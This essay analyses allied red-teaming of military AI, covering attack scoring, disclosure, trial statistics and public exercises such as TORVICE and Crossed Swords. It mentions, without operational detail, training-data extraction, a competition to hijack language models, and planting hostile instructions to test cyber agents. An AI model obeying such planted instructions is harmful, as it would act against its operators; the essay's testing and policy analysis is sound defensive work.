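P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle slowed to half its speed has a P of 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each rescaled to between zero and one. The three θ values are weights that reflect how much each factor matters in the setting. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack makes the bottom of the fraction smaller and the score higher.

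If the weights are all one third and P, T and C are all 0.5, the score is 1 / 0.5 = 2. DARPA wants scores 10 per cent above the baseline at the month-three experiment, 20 per cent above at month six and 40 per cent above at month nine. In this example, the month-nine target is 2.8. The team could reach it by cutting its time and cost by about 43 per cent each while slowing the vehicle no more than before. This may be a real gain for an attacker, but a reader who saw only the 40 per cent increase might think the vehicle was more fragile than first measured.

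The owner also needs to know how bad each flaw is, which depends on the harm it could do, how easily an enemy could use it, and whether the operators would notice in time. Allies will not always agree on this, because an hour's delay to a supply vehicle may be a nuisance to one army but cause another's mission to fail. I doubt they could settle on one severity score. They could more easily agree to record the same facts (what happened, how often, with what access) and let each country score the flaw itself.

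Red teams need to take particular care when measuring how often an attack works, because many AI systems can respond differently to the same input. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI, cites a study which found that most tools for testing language models treat each run as an isolated event, when they should combine the results of many runs. If an attack works one time in 20, an ally that tries it ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and may wrongly report that its own system is immune.

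### Reporting to the owner and testing again

At the end of the exercise, the red team shows the system's owner each weakness and argues for how serious it is, and the two decide how to respond. The owner of an allied system can be hard to identify, because one ministry may have bought it, another country's company may have built it, and several other armies may be running it. Sinha and colleagues describe what happens when a warning reaches only one of the parties. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Allies should therefore agree before the exercise who will receive the report, especially since secrecy rules may delay it for some of them.

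After the owner changes the system, the red team should repeat the original attack, then try variations in case the change defeats only the exact version in the report. Somebody also has to run a regression test, which checks whether the change has broken something that used to work. A joint exercise is likely to fall short at this stage because, by the time a supplier has produced a fix, the national teams have gone home and spent their budgets. Governments can avoid this by paying for the retest at the start.

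SABER covers only part of this last stage. The red team will share what it learns with the people who run the vehicles, but DARPA lists making the systems more robust as out of scope.

Some weaknesses will remain after any number of retests. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied deceptive inputs to image classifiers for more than a decade and made little progress against them. They recommend recording such a weakness as a class and each attack as an instance of it, and building defences around the model. A retest can then measure whether an attack now takes more resources, or whether an operator or a second sensor now catches the error, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

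### What existing programmes have found

The Pentagon's AI office has used crowds of testers in its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. An exercise in spring 2024 offered a financial bounty, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence later ran a pilot on military medicine. In the pilot, more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions (OrangeSlices AI, *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*). They produced over 800 findings, which the Pentagon called "potential vulnerabilities and biases" (Nextgov, *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities*, 2025).

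That is about four findings per person, but the total is hard to interpret. Some findings may be duplicates, and "potential" suggests that nobody had yet confirmed them all. The number of attempts also matters, because 800 problems in 1,000 conversations would be a reason not to use the models, while 800 in 100,000 might not be. In the long run, the exercise may be more useful as a source of test material. Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, reports on plans to turn the results into data sets that the Pentagon can use to test later tools.

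The pilot had 200 participants, a small number compared with the 1.7 million people who have now used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the department red-team models before deployment and test them routinely throughout their life.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public exercises that Humane Intelligence also helped to run in late 2024. The first was a pilot with NIST, open online to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in deliberately harmless settings. The tasks were to get a meal planner to give dangerous food advice, a travel adviser to produce errors or absurd itineraries, and a film guide to reveal spoilers.

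The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, in October 2024. Two teams attacked office software and other generative tools that four model owners had submitted. They also judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teams. Allies could copy this arrangement, with an open, unclassified round to find talented people and a closed round in which those people test important systems.

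The Singapore exercise comes closest to a multinational one. Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tested language models for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, partly in person and partly online. Local participants can recognise an insult or a stereotype that a tester from elsewhere would miss. The same should hold for a military chatbot that Polish or Korean officers use in their own languages. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most testing is still in English.

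Kennedy and colleagues report that the Singapore exercise produced useful data for building new tests and identified areas for further work, which the government is pursuing. They are enthusiastic about all three exercises, but several of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, and they don't report how many attacks succeeded. The Singapore exercise does show that institutions in nine countries can apply one method, but those institutions did not have to share secrets, and sharing secrets is the hard part for militaries.

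Two allied governments have since analysed the same attack data, which came from a public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models. As in Singapore, the targets were civilian. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute worked on the analysis with the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers.

SABER is the most relevant programme, but there is less to report from it. DARPA's programme summary, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". DARPA also cites Bastian's view that nobody has a well-developed way to assess the systems already in use. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract to develop attack techniques for SABER. As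 of early December 2026, DARPA appears to have published no results from the exercises. The programme may still be in the middle of its 24 months, and much of what it finds will probably be secret.

### What a clean test proves

A system that passes every trial could still have a failure rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. So 300 clean trials show, at that confidence level, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 clean trials.

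This gives allies a good reason to pool their results. If three countries each run 100 trials without a failure, each can put an upper bound of only 3 per cent on the failure rate, but pooling their 300 trials lowers the bound to 1 per cent. Pooling works only if the countries tested the same version of the system in comparable conditions. The trials must also be independent, and 300 flights over one valley on one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300 because they share the same terrain and weather.

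Even a large number of ordinary trials can miss a rare disaster. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. At that rate, 300 randomly chosen sorties would pass without a shootdown more than 98 per cent of the time, and it would take roughly 60,000 sorties without one to show that the rate was no higher. A red team finds such failures faster by choosing hard cases, such as an aircraft with a dead transponder, but its results therefore do not give the failure rate in normal service.

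Two national teams that attack the same system independently can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed. For example, one team might find 40 flaws and the other 30, with 12 on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, which is 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws in the system, the total is 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap (here, 40 × 30 / 12 = 100). Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

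I would treat the 100 as a rough figure, because the estimate would be 150 if the overlap had been 8, and 75 if it had been 16. Teams also have to agree on when two findings are the same flaw, which is another use for ATLAS.

The estimate also tends to be too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, half of them easy to find and half hard, and each team finds 60 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each team then finds 35 flaws, and on average about 18.5 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 35 × 35 / 18.5, or about 66 flaws in total. The teams would believe they had found more than three quarters of the flaws when they had found about half.

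Teams with the same training and tools will have more findings in common for the same reason, which lowers the estimate further. If the teams divide the work, with one attacking sensors and the other attacking text, their findings will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. This is a reason to keep national teams apart at first, with each free to attack the whole system, and to let them compare notes and attack together only after they have handed in their lists.

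Neither calculation holds against an enemy who adapts. The 3/n bound applies to future trials that resemble past ones, but an enemy looks for the unusual case that makes the system fail and then repeats it. A system that fails on one input in 10,000 may fail nearly every time once an enemy finds that input. The two-team estimate covers only flaws that similar teams could find with the same methods. An enemy may have other methods and needs only one flaw that works. Both numbers are still useful for checking claims that a system is safe because a short test went well.

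### Making owners and attackers accountable

Critics doubt that current AI red-teaming deserves the confidence governments place in it. Majumdar and colleagues write that the field has not agreed on scope, structure or criteria for success. They trace the practice to nineteenth-century Prussian army wargames, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and think its value lay in making planners question their assumptions. Attacking a finished chatbot comes too late for that, so an allied red team that followed their advice would start before the purchase, by asking whether the mission needs AI at all. They also think red-teaming is only for show unless the organisation records each finding, ranks it, fixes what it can and checks the fix.

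Sinha and colleagues are more concerned with the relationship between attackers and owners. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the older cyber kind. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stage in which the parties agree on terms, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what militaries do behind closed doors, but the gap is striking. The remedy they propose is to give duties to both sides:

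| Matter | Duties of the system's owner | Duties of the red team |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Set out the scope, the threats to imitate and the evidence it wants | Advise on the rules from experience, then keep to them |
| Legal risk | Protect people who test in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the limits |
| Disclosure | Set a policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report weaknesses in line with that policy |
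| Warning others | Decide who will coordinate the warning, and keep the red team informed | Give the warning if that is its job, and otherwise ask what has happened |

Most of this would carry over to allies, except publication, since no army will publish its own drones' weaknesses. The nearest equivalent is a deadline for the owner to tell the other nations that run the system. Enforcement is also weaker between governments, because a company that ignores a report may face an angry researcher and bad press, while a ministry that does nothing about a secret finding risks little beyond some loss of goodwill at the next exercise.

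Researchers also disagree about whether cyber security is the right model. Some want separate disclosure centres and bounty schemes for AI, because they think it differs too much from other software and that cyber procedures would hold the field back. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't distinguish between AI and other software. That seems right for a drone, since an enemy can attack its model, radio or camera. But cyber red-teaming begins with an adversary, and no adversary caused the Patriot battery to classify a returning Tornado as a missile. Allies that borrow the cyber procedures should also run trials in which nobody attacks and something ordinary breaks.

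## What allied exercises have tested so far

Since 2023, allied forces have held more than a dozen exercises and trials that involved AI. Some used AI to run the exercise or to help participants do their jobs. In others, engineers tried to get AI systems from several nations to work together. Most did not try to make the AI fail, although allies learn most about weaknesses when somebody attacks the AI systems themselves. The clearest public example of such an attack took place in South Australia in late 2023.

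### AI as a tool in the exercise

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which runs exercises for the alliance's headquarters, held its first AI-enabled wargame on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played the whole game without people. It told a coherent story but committed "critical procedural failures". In the second, people played with the AI's help, and it taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. For the third, the staff put the rules into a structured format, and the AI followed them much better.

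Allied bodies rarely publish a failure, a fix and a retest together. The centre gave no numbers, though, so outsiders can't tell how often the AI broke the rules before or after the change. If the same people played in both of the later phases, practice may explain some of the improvement. The first phase is still a useful warning for headquarters that draft plans with language models. A plan can read well but move a brigade faster than its lorries can drive, and an officer who checks only whether the plan reads coherently will miss the error.

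The centre also used AI in a much larger exercise, Steadfast Deterrence, which ended on 13 May 2026 after nine days. About 8,000 staff took part, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 concludes* (2026). The centre used Maven to help with the script and the opposing forces. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) explains that the script is a long list of invented incidents that force a headquarters to react, and that writing it is among the most laborious parts of preparing an exercise. That command, which modernises NATO's forces, planned to test a first usable version of the scripting tool in another exercise, Steadfast Duel, in October 2026.

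NATO has published no evaluation of how the AI performed in Steadfast Deterrence. NTSA, an American training and simulation association, reports that the Joint Warfare Centre wants to get industry's help with AI and to look at some of the centre's shortcomings from the exercise. There is no public list of those shortcomings, and they may have little to do with AI. The centre's commander, von Butler, also told companies that any system they offer must work at the NATO Secret level, which limits who can test it.

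In October 2026, teams from 13 countries practised responding to hybrid threats, which combine disinformation, cyberattacks, sabotage and political pressure. The exercise, SYNESIS 2026, used a Latvian AI simulation of a society to show how events would develop and how the public would react, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026). Jānis Sārts, who directs NATO's centre for strategic communications, said that some teams were performing well and others still had work to do. The reliability of that judgement depends on how realistic the simulation is. If a minister's statement calms simulated citizens more easily than it would calm real ones, the teams will learn to rely too heavily on statements.

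The attackers used AI in an exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, at the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC). About a third of JATEC's 60 staff are Ukrainian, according to *Ukraine nearly routed NATO team in cyberwar simulation based on Russian scenario*. Over three days in 2026, Ukrainian specialists playing a hostile state caused a power cut, a flood and a banking failure in a fictional country, and spread AI-generated posts to turn its people against their government. NATO's teams won narrowly, by protecting the infrastructure in two of the three scenarios, as FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO’s Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026) recounts. (FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.)

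Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, a German officer cited by FDD, thought the Ukrainians were more creative, faster and better with AI. She also found that government ministries often worked alongside each other without cooperating. The Bydgoszcz exercise was red-teaming in a broad sense, but its target was a group of governments and their public messages. The AI's contribution is also hard to judge, because the Ukrainians had years of wartime experience and no public account includes a round in which they attacked without AI.

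### Crossed Swords 2026

Crossed Swords is a cyber exercise that trains military staff and technical specialists in attack as well as defence. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training institution in Tallinn, organises it. The active phase of the 2026 exercise ran from 2 to 6 November, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026).

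The use of AI agents was new to NATO's Crossed Swords exercise. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that participants built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations. They used Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving vetted defenders access to its cyber security models, and OpenAI helped them (Tucker, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, 2026). Daybreak is usually used for defensive tasks, such as reviewing code and testing fixes, but Kovacs describes the exercise as training in offensive operations (*NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, 2026).

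*NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the organisers emphasised keeping humans in charge. They have not published any findings on how well that worked. Other allies would benefit from knowing which actions an agent could take without approval, how often a person refused a request, and whether anyone caught an agent's mistake before it did damage. The exercise ended only a month ago, so such findings may still appear.

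The previous year's exercise showed a little more about human judgement. In *Exercise Crossed Swords*, Dall and Hladky (2025), the exercise's director and deputy director, describe running openly available language models on their own server, which had limited computing power. Participants planned operations first without AI and then with it, using NATO's planning directive and unclassified papers about the scenario. The models could produce results in seconds that would have taken people hours, but only an expert could judge whether the output was correct and what was missing.

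Dall and Hladky did not give an error rate. Their participants had worked through the planning once before they had the AI, so the second round would have been easier even without it. The advice from 2025 may not be enough for the agents of 2026. In 2025 an expert could correct a plan before anyone acted on it, but an agent that carries out a cyber operation may act before the expert has finished reading.

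None of the accounts of the 2026 exercise mentions an attack on the agents. The organisers could easily have planted a file of hostile instructions in the network to see whether an agent followed them. An exercise network is a good place to try this, because an agent that follows the instructions there harms nobody.

### Using AI to find weaknesses in NATO's own systems

NATO also uses Daybreak outside exercises. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts the alliance's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2 December 2026) reported that the alliance was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems, while American and Canadian officials dealt with intrusions that involved AI.

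Most of those systems are presumably ordinary networks and software, so this is not red-teaming of AI. NATO has not said publicly whether the search extends to AI systems such as Maven, or whether anyone is attacking the models doing the searching.

European civilian agencies have published more about how well the method works. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which responds to attacks on EU institutions, used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them, or about 84, Zorz reports. Few of the findings they checked were false alarms, but the figure doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed.

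Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, went through nearly the whole learning cycle. Its researchers used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment and checked the findings on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and the researchers confirmed that these stopped the attacks they had seen. They could publish this because MikroTik sells to the public and needed its customers to install the fixes.

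### AI systems from several nations working together

The AUKUS partners held their first joint AI trial in Britain in April 2023, with more than 70 military, civilian and industry staff. *UK Hosts Inaugural AUKUS AI & Autonomy Trial* (Rees, 2023) describes a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles that had to detect and track military targets. The vehicles at the trial included a British Challenger 2 tank and an OT-90, an infantry carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. Teams from the three countries trained recognition models together and flew them on one another's drones.

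The AUKUS partners also retrained models while the drones were in the air, which the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) describes as a world first. When the drones needed to find a new type of target, staff updated a model to recognise it and sent the new version to the other two nations. Allies could share corrections the same way. If a British drone mistook a tractor for a gun, staff could improve the model and put it on Australian and American drones soon afterwards.

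A bad model would spread as quickly as a good one. Retraining a model on a new target can make it worse at recognising an old one, and a model that improves on British cameras may get worse on Australian ones. A regression test on old images from every nation's drones would reveal these problems before the model is shared. Rees says the teams applied test and evaluation processes, but the partners have published neither the tests nor the results.

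The next such trial took place in the United States in February and March 2024. Savage and Majumdar report in *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials* that drones from all three countries shared airspace and that a joint AI team retrained their models. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory announced "significant improvements" since the first trial but did not quantify them.

The partners have since moved further into maritime operations. In October 2024, operators in Australia controlled autonomous systems off the American coast, while operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, according to the Australian Department of Defence. In July 2025, an Australian patrol aircraft carried jointly developed algorithms that analyse sounds that floating sensors pick up. The department reports that the algorithms let the partners find submarines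 faster than human operators could alone, but it gives no false alarm rate.

In late 2025, more than 200 people tested about 30 systems off Australia's east coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes as they look ahead* (2026) describes the partners' plans to move in 2026 towards a shared approach to command software and a common baseline for autonomous equipment. Common software would make joint tests easier to arrange, and more necessary because the three navies would share its weaknesses. The series continued in October 2026 with the trial off Southern California.

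The latest successor on land is the Army Warfighting Experiment, held on Salisbury Plain in March 2026. Over three weeks, Australian, American and British soldiers searched woodland for targets using swarms of up to six drones, compared with two in earlier exercises. The drones divided the search area among themselves and sent images back to the operators. The soldiers also exchanged data through a shared command hub. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reports that the models improved through repeated rounds of identification and confirmation in nearly constant rain, and that staff again retrained models in the field and exchanged them.

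If operators supplied those confirmations, the method depends on their attention. When a tired operator accepts a wrong label, the model trains on the error and may then pass to two other armies. The experiment ended with assessed missions that tested the operators' effectiveness and the swarm's technical limits. Those assessments would be the most useful result for other allies, but the department did not publish any scores.

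The US Air Force has run experiments in which allied officers and AI work in the same command post. In Capstone 24B, held in Nevada from 2 to 12 December 2024, crews from the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain used AI to try to find mobile missile launchers and command centres faster. A Canadian major led the multinational cell. Defense One's *Canada, other allies play a key role in some military AI experiments* reports that the Americans supplied Maven and other AI software. The partners therefore mainly contributed people and expertise.

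Lieutenant Colonel Micah Graber, one of the Air Force officers involved, told Defense One that the AI helped, but people still had too many tasks and "some of the operators were a little overwhelmed". The Air Force is now trying to filter the messages and targets that reach them. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, it continued its experiments in 2025 with the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, in which Canada and Britain took part. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that one of these experiments compared how quickly people and machines produced recommendations and how many options each came up with.

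CWIX, which NATO holds in Poland, is the largest exercise for connecting allied systems. In June 2026, nearly 4,000 people from 46 nations tested more than 500 digital systems there, and Polskie Radio's *NATO's largest interoperability exercise wraps up in Poland with 40,000 system tests* (2026) gives a total of over 40,000 tests. CWIX is meant to test whether systems can exchange information, and it is not clear how many of them used AI. But the event already brings together the systems' owners, the equipment and the permissions, so it would be a good place for joint red-teaming.

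### AI systems under attack

The trial in South Australia was called TORVICE, for Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment. Britain and the United States sent unarmed robotic ground vehicles to the Cultana training area, where they stood in for autonomous rocket launchers and other vehicles on long-range strike missions. Australian scientists then attacked the vehicles, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). The trial aimed to find and fix the vehicles' weaknesses.

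The scientists used electronic warfare, which disrupts radio and radar, and electro-optical attacks, which interfere with cameras and similar sensors. They also attacked the signals, such as GPS, that vehicles use for position, navigation and timing. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* also mentions lasers and says that, while under attack, the vehicles carried out many missions, including route reconnaissance.

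Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, called the work "rigorous red teaming". That seems fair, because one nation attacked two others' systems with their agreement, and all three had an interest in the findings. The work also avoided a common problem with national tests, in which the attackers work for the same ministry as the system's buyers.

TORVICE covered only part of what an enemy might try. All the attacks on the public list target the vehicles' sensors, radio links or navigation. The governments do not mention poisoned training data, objects painted to fool a recognition model, or attempts to mislead the operators. They also do not say how much the Australians knew about the vehicles beforehand.

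The partners have not published any results. It would help just to know how many "a large number of missions" is. If the vehicles had completed 30 comparable missions without a failure, the rule from the previous section would put the failure rate under those attacks at no more than about 10 per cent. The partners would also need to explain what they counted as a failure. A vehicle that stops when it loses GPS may be working as designed, but a rocket launcher that stops in the open is an easy target.

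It is unclear whether the AUKUS partners have repeated the exercise. Janes reports that the maritime trial in late 2025 included new electronic warfare and deception equipment from two companies that had won an AUKUS competition in 2024. The trial would have been a good opportunity to use that equipment against the partners' own autonomous vessels, but the public accounts mention only that the partners tested the equipment.

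### How much the public record can show

These are the exercises with the most useful public accounts:

| Exercise | Role of AI | What the organisers examined | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS trial, April 2023 | Working together | Recognising targets; retraining and exchanging models | The exchanges worked; no accuracy figures |
| TORVICE, late 2023 | Under attack | How robotic vehicles behave when attacked | Types of attack; no results |
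| Capstone 24B, December 2024 | Tool for a multinational crew | Finding mobile targets faster | Some operators were overwhelmed |
| Joint Warfare Centre wargame, November 2025 | Tool | Playing, explaining and applying the rules | Serious failures, then improvement; no figures |
| Army Warfighting Experiment, March 2026 | Working together | Operators' effectiveness; limits of the swarm | Larger swarms; no scores |
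| Steadfast Deterrence, May 2026 | Tool | Headquarters staff, with AI helping to run the script | What the AI did; no evaluation of it |
| JATEC exercise, 2026 | Tool for the attackers | Protecting infrastructure and public trust | NATO teams lost one scenario of three and coordinated poorly |
| Crossed Swords, November 2026 | Tool | Building and using agents in cyber operations | What participants built; no findings |

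Only TORVICE involved an attack on the AI-controlled systems themselves. Three of the eight exercises led to a published failure, but the AI itself failed only in the wargame. The Nevada failure came from overworked operators, and the Bydgoszcz failure came from poor coordination. In none of the eight did allies attack an AI system and then publish how it failed. The list is not complete, and another trial may well have done both.

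Classified testing may also exist. A government that had stopped an ally's robotic launcher with a jammer would have good reason to keep that secret, so the lack of published failures is poor evidence either that nobody has looked for them or that the systems are robust. AUKUS defence ministers announced in December 2023 that they would bring resilient AI and autonomy into national programmes during 2024. TORVICE had taken place shortly before, and outsiders can't tell whether anything the Australians found changed what the three countries later adopted.

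The source of an account also affects how much it reveals. Press offices, which tend to announce firsts, wrote most of the AUKUS accounts. Graber and Rotter were more candid, and they were describing work they had seen themselves. The Joint Warfare Centre could be open partly because it was reporting on a game, not a weapon. The AUKUS governments probably wouldn't help an enemy by publishing how many missions they ran and whether they retested a fix, as long as they kept the method of attack secret.

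Allies outside a trial may get only the public account of it. A Polish officer preparing to use Maven can learn from these accounts that the system helps script NATO exercises and that American and allied crews have used it to look for missile launchers. The officer would have to learn privately from an ally whether anyone has attacked the system and what happened.

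## Standards for people and machines working together

In the Nevada trial of December 2024, the software helped, but the operators had more tasks than they could manage. Another ally can use that finding only if it knows how many recommendations each operator received, how long they had for each and which they were allowed to refuse. A shared standard for human–machine teaming would set these conditions before an exercise, or at least require each ally to record its own.

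### Requirements that evaluators can test

A requirement is testable if evaluators from two countries, watching the same trial, would agree on whether the system and its operators had met it. Many phrases that governments use about military AI are too vague to meet this test. The table gives a testable and an untestable requirement for each of nine matters that a standard would have to cover. The numbers are invented for illustration.

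| Matter | Testable | Not testable |
|---|---|---|
| Who may approve | The system accepts approval for a strike only from officers on the mission's list | A human remains responsible for every strike |
| Confidence | Of labels shown with 90 per cent confidence, 85 to 95 per cent prove correct on the user's own images | The operator understands how sure the model is |
| Sources | The operator can open the original image behind any label within five seconds | Recommendations are transparent |
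| Limits | A warning appears in at least 95 of 100 trials in weather for which nobody has tested the model | The operator is aware of the system's limits |
| Time to decide | The operator has the evidence for at least 60 seconds in 95 per cent of trials | The operator has adequate time |
| Override | Anyone on the crew can stop an engagement within two seconds | Humans keep meaningful control |
| Fallback | If the AI fails, the crew resumes its essential tasks by hand within ten minutes | The system fails gracefully |
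| Training and currency (recent practice) | In the past 90 days, the operator caught at least 14 of 20 planted errors | Operators are properly trained |
| Logging | An outside team can reconstruct from the log what the operator saw and did | The system is auditable |

An approval has to cover something definite. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against one formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still allows the drones to hunt for them one by one. A standard could remove the doubt by making an approval lapse after a set time, or when the target no longer matches its description.

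Testing a model's confidence scores takes some work. To estimate how often a model is right when its confidence score is 90 per cent, to within five percentage points, evaluators need about 140 cases where they know the true answer (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138). Each ally would need its own 140, because a model whose scores are accurate on British images may be overconfident on Polish ones. Collecting that many pictures of lorries is easy enough, but an ally may not have 140 of a rare type of missile launcher, in which case it would be more honest to display no percentage.

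The time an operator has to decide on each target depends on the operator's workload as well as the target's deadline. An operator who receives 80 recommendations an hour has 45 seconds for each, even if the targets will not move for hours. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that targeting with AI may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A standard that set a minimum time per target would therefore also need to limit the number of targets per operator.

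Some tasks do not allow a 60-second wait. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute in all, and a crew facing a ballistic missile may have less. For missile defence, a useful rule would specify in advance what the machine may do when nobody has time to check, and which aircraft must keep clear of it.

Small details of screen design can affect overrides as much as formal authority does. For example, an operator may have full authority to reject a label but have to type a reason to do so, while accepting it takes one click. Rejecting is then slower, which matters to a tired operator with a queue of targets. Evaluators can check for this by counting the steps each choice takes.

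Planted errors are a good way to check whether operators are still alert. They should appear unannounced during ordinary training, and the pass mark should allow for bad luck. If a military wants operators who catch 80 per cent of wrong labels and sets the pass mark at 16 out of 20, an operator who does catch 80 per cent will still fail about 37 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 14, that operator passes about 91 per cent of the time, and one who catches only half of the errors passes about 6 per cent of the time.

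The vague phrases in the right-hand column are still useful because they give the purpose of the numbers and cover cases that nobody thought to measure, such as an operator who has the evidence on screen for the full 60 seconds but spends that time answering the radio. But an ally that receives another ally's test report can do little with the statement that operators had adequate time.

### What exists, and how far it binds anyone

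NATO's six principles of responsible use are a political commitment. They set no thresholds, and a member that falls short faces no penalty. The principle closest to human–machine teaming is governability, which calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is a forum and does not regulate or license members' systems.

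The board has tried to produce something more concrete. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) announced the start of work on a certification standard, with quality controls, to help industry and institutions check new AI projects against international law and NATO's values. The standard was due by the end of 2023, but NATO does not appear to have published a finished version. Nguyen's presentation *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (2024) lists the alliance's earlier work on data and AI. This is mostly strategies, policies and plans, including a 2022 plan on autonomy, and an engineer could not test a control station against any of them.

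NATO's standardisation agreements, or STANAGs, are more specific. Members negotiate a technical standard, and each then decides whether to ratify it, with or without reservations, and puts it into its own national rules. STANAG 4586, on the control of drones, shows how such an agreement can allow for different degrees of cooperation. It standardises the messages that pass between a drone, its control station and the wider command network, and it defines five levels of interoperability:

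1. The control station receives the drone's data indirectly, through another station.
2. It receives the data directly from the drone.
3. It also controls the drone's payload, such as a camera.
4. It also controls the drone's flight, except for launch and recovery.
5. It controls everything, including launch and recovery.

Under STANAG 4586, an ally can let a partner control an aircraft's camera without letting it fly the aircraft, and both understand this arrangement as "level 3". The agreement's fourth edition dates from 2017, before language models and most of today's recognition software. A control station can comply with the agreement even if its operator has had no training, because the agreement deals far more with equipment than with judgement.

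America's main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It binds the department's own staff and forces, but the department can change or waive it without asking Congress. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before they enter service, unless they are exempt.

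The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does. Nor does it ban autonomous weapons, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised version because officials can grant waivers and because it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

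Just Security notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" still has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a fair reason to leave a single number out of the directive, but it does not rule out setting a separate number for each weapon once its circumstances are known.

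The same weapon can also fall into different categories depending on who uses it. Anduril, an American drone maker, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. Yet according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, operators in the field had to approve each engagement. An ally that bought the drone and dropped that step would be using the same machine as a more autonomous weapon. A report on the Altius's performance would have to specify which procedure the operators followed.

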